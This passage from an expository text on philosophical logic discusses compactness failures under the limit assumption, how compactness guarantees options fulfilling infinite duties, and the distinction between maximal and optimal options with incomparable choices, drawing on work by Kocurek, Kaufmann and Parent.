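A logic is compact if every set of sentences can be true together whenever each of its finite subsets can. The agent's duties show how this can fail. Any finite number of the sentences "the agent acts at some time", "it does not act at step 1", "it does not act at step 2" and so on can be true together, but they cannot all be true.

Kocurek shows that the limit assumption can also make a logic fail to be compact. Take an infinite list of possible events, and suppose that if event 1 or event 2 happened, event 1 would not; if event 2 or event 3 happened, event 2 would not; and so on. Each of these sentences means that the next event happens in some world closer than any in which the previous one does. Any finite number of them can be true together, because they require only a finite series of closer and closer worlds. They cannot all be true together, because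 that would require an endless series, which the limit assumption rules out.

So the full set of sentences is contradictory, but no proof can show this, because a proof uses only finitely many of them. The problem does not arise if the limit assumption applies only to conditions that a sentence of the language can express.

The limit assumption guarantees that if each of infinitely many things would be true under some condition, then all of them would be true together. Its defenders value this principle. The corresponding principle for obligation, that if an agent ought to do each of infinitely many things then it ought to do all of them, fails for the agent that can delay.

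Compactness can also guarantee that an agent with an endless list of duties has an option that fulfils them all. Suppose the set of options is compact, the agent can fulfil any finite number of the duties together, and, for each duty, the set of options that fulfil it contains all its limits. Let xₙ be an option that fulfils the first n duties. Some subsequence of these options converges to an option x. For each duty, all options in the subsequence fulfil it from some point on, so x fulfils it too.

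Lewis's rule gives another proof of the extreme value theorem. Under the rule, the agent ought to earn at least v for every v below the supremum. If the value function is upper semicontinuous, the set of options worth at least v contains all its limits. So for any sequence of values rising to the supremum, some option is worth at least every value in the sequence and is therefore optimal.

For the agent that can delay, the requirement to act at some time violates the condition about limits. In a sequence of policies that each act later than the last, every policy meets the requirement, but the sequence converges to never acting, which does not meet it.

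### Optimal and maximal options

Parent, in *Maximality vs. Optimality in Dyadic Deontic Logic*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every option, and maximal if no option is better than it. Every optimal option is maximal. If any two options can be compared, every maximal option is also optimal, because an option that is no better than it must be equally good or worse. When some options are incomparable, the two can differ:

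| Options | Maximal | Optimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two equally good jobs | Both | Both |
| Two incomparable jobs | Both | Neither |
| Any whole number of dollars | None | None |
| A painting, or any whole number of dollars, if the painting is incomparable with every sum | The painting | None |

In the last row, the painting is maximal only because it cannot be compared with any other option. No sum of money is maximal, because a larger sum is always better. An agent that had to choose a maximal option would therefore have to take the painting, even though it has no reason to think the painting is better than a billion dollars.

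*The Limit Assumption* (Kaufmann, 2017) uses an example with the same structure to show that requiring some maximal world to exist is not enough. We should also require that, for every world, some maximal world is at least as good. The options in the last row fail this second requirement, because no maximal option is at least as good as one dollar.

Maximal options can also be poor choices when small differences are imperceptible. *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation* (Parent, 2024) gives an example in which a trip to Australia with a $100 bonus is better than the same trip without it. The trip without the bonus also includes a visit to the dentist. In a series of such trips, the pain at the dentist increases imperceptibly from one trip to the next, so each trip is as good as the one before, but by the last trip the pain is excruciating. If the last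 trip is too different from the one with the bonus for the two to be comparable, both are maximal.

A stricter standard, strong maximality, rules out the painful trip. It requires that no option is better than the chosen one or than any option linked to it by a series of equally good ones. The painful trip is linked in this way to the ordinary trip without the bonus, and the ordinary trip with the bonus is better than that.

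An agent with incomparable options can also make itself worse off by switching between them. Suppose it can take a job with long hours that pays 61, the same job at 60, or a job with short hours that pays 40, which is incomparable with both. It could swap the job that pays 61 for the one with short hours, then swap that for the job that pays 60. Neither swap is for a worse job, but the agent ends up with less pay for the same hours. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.
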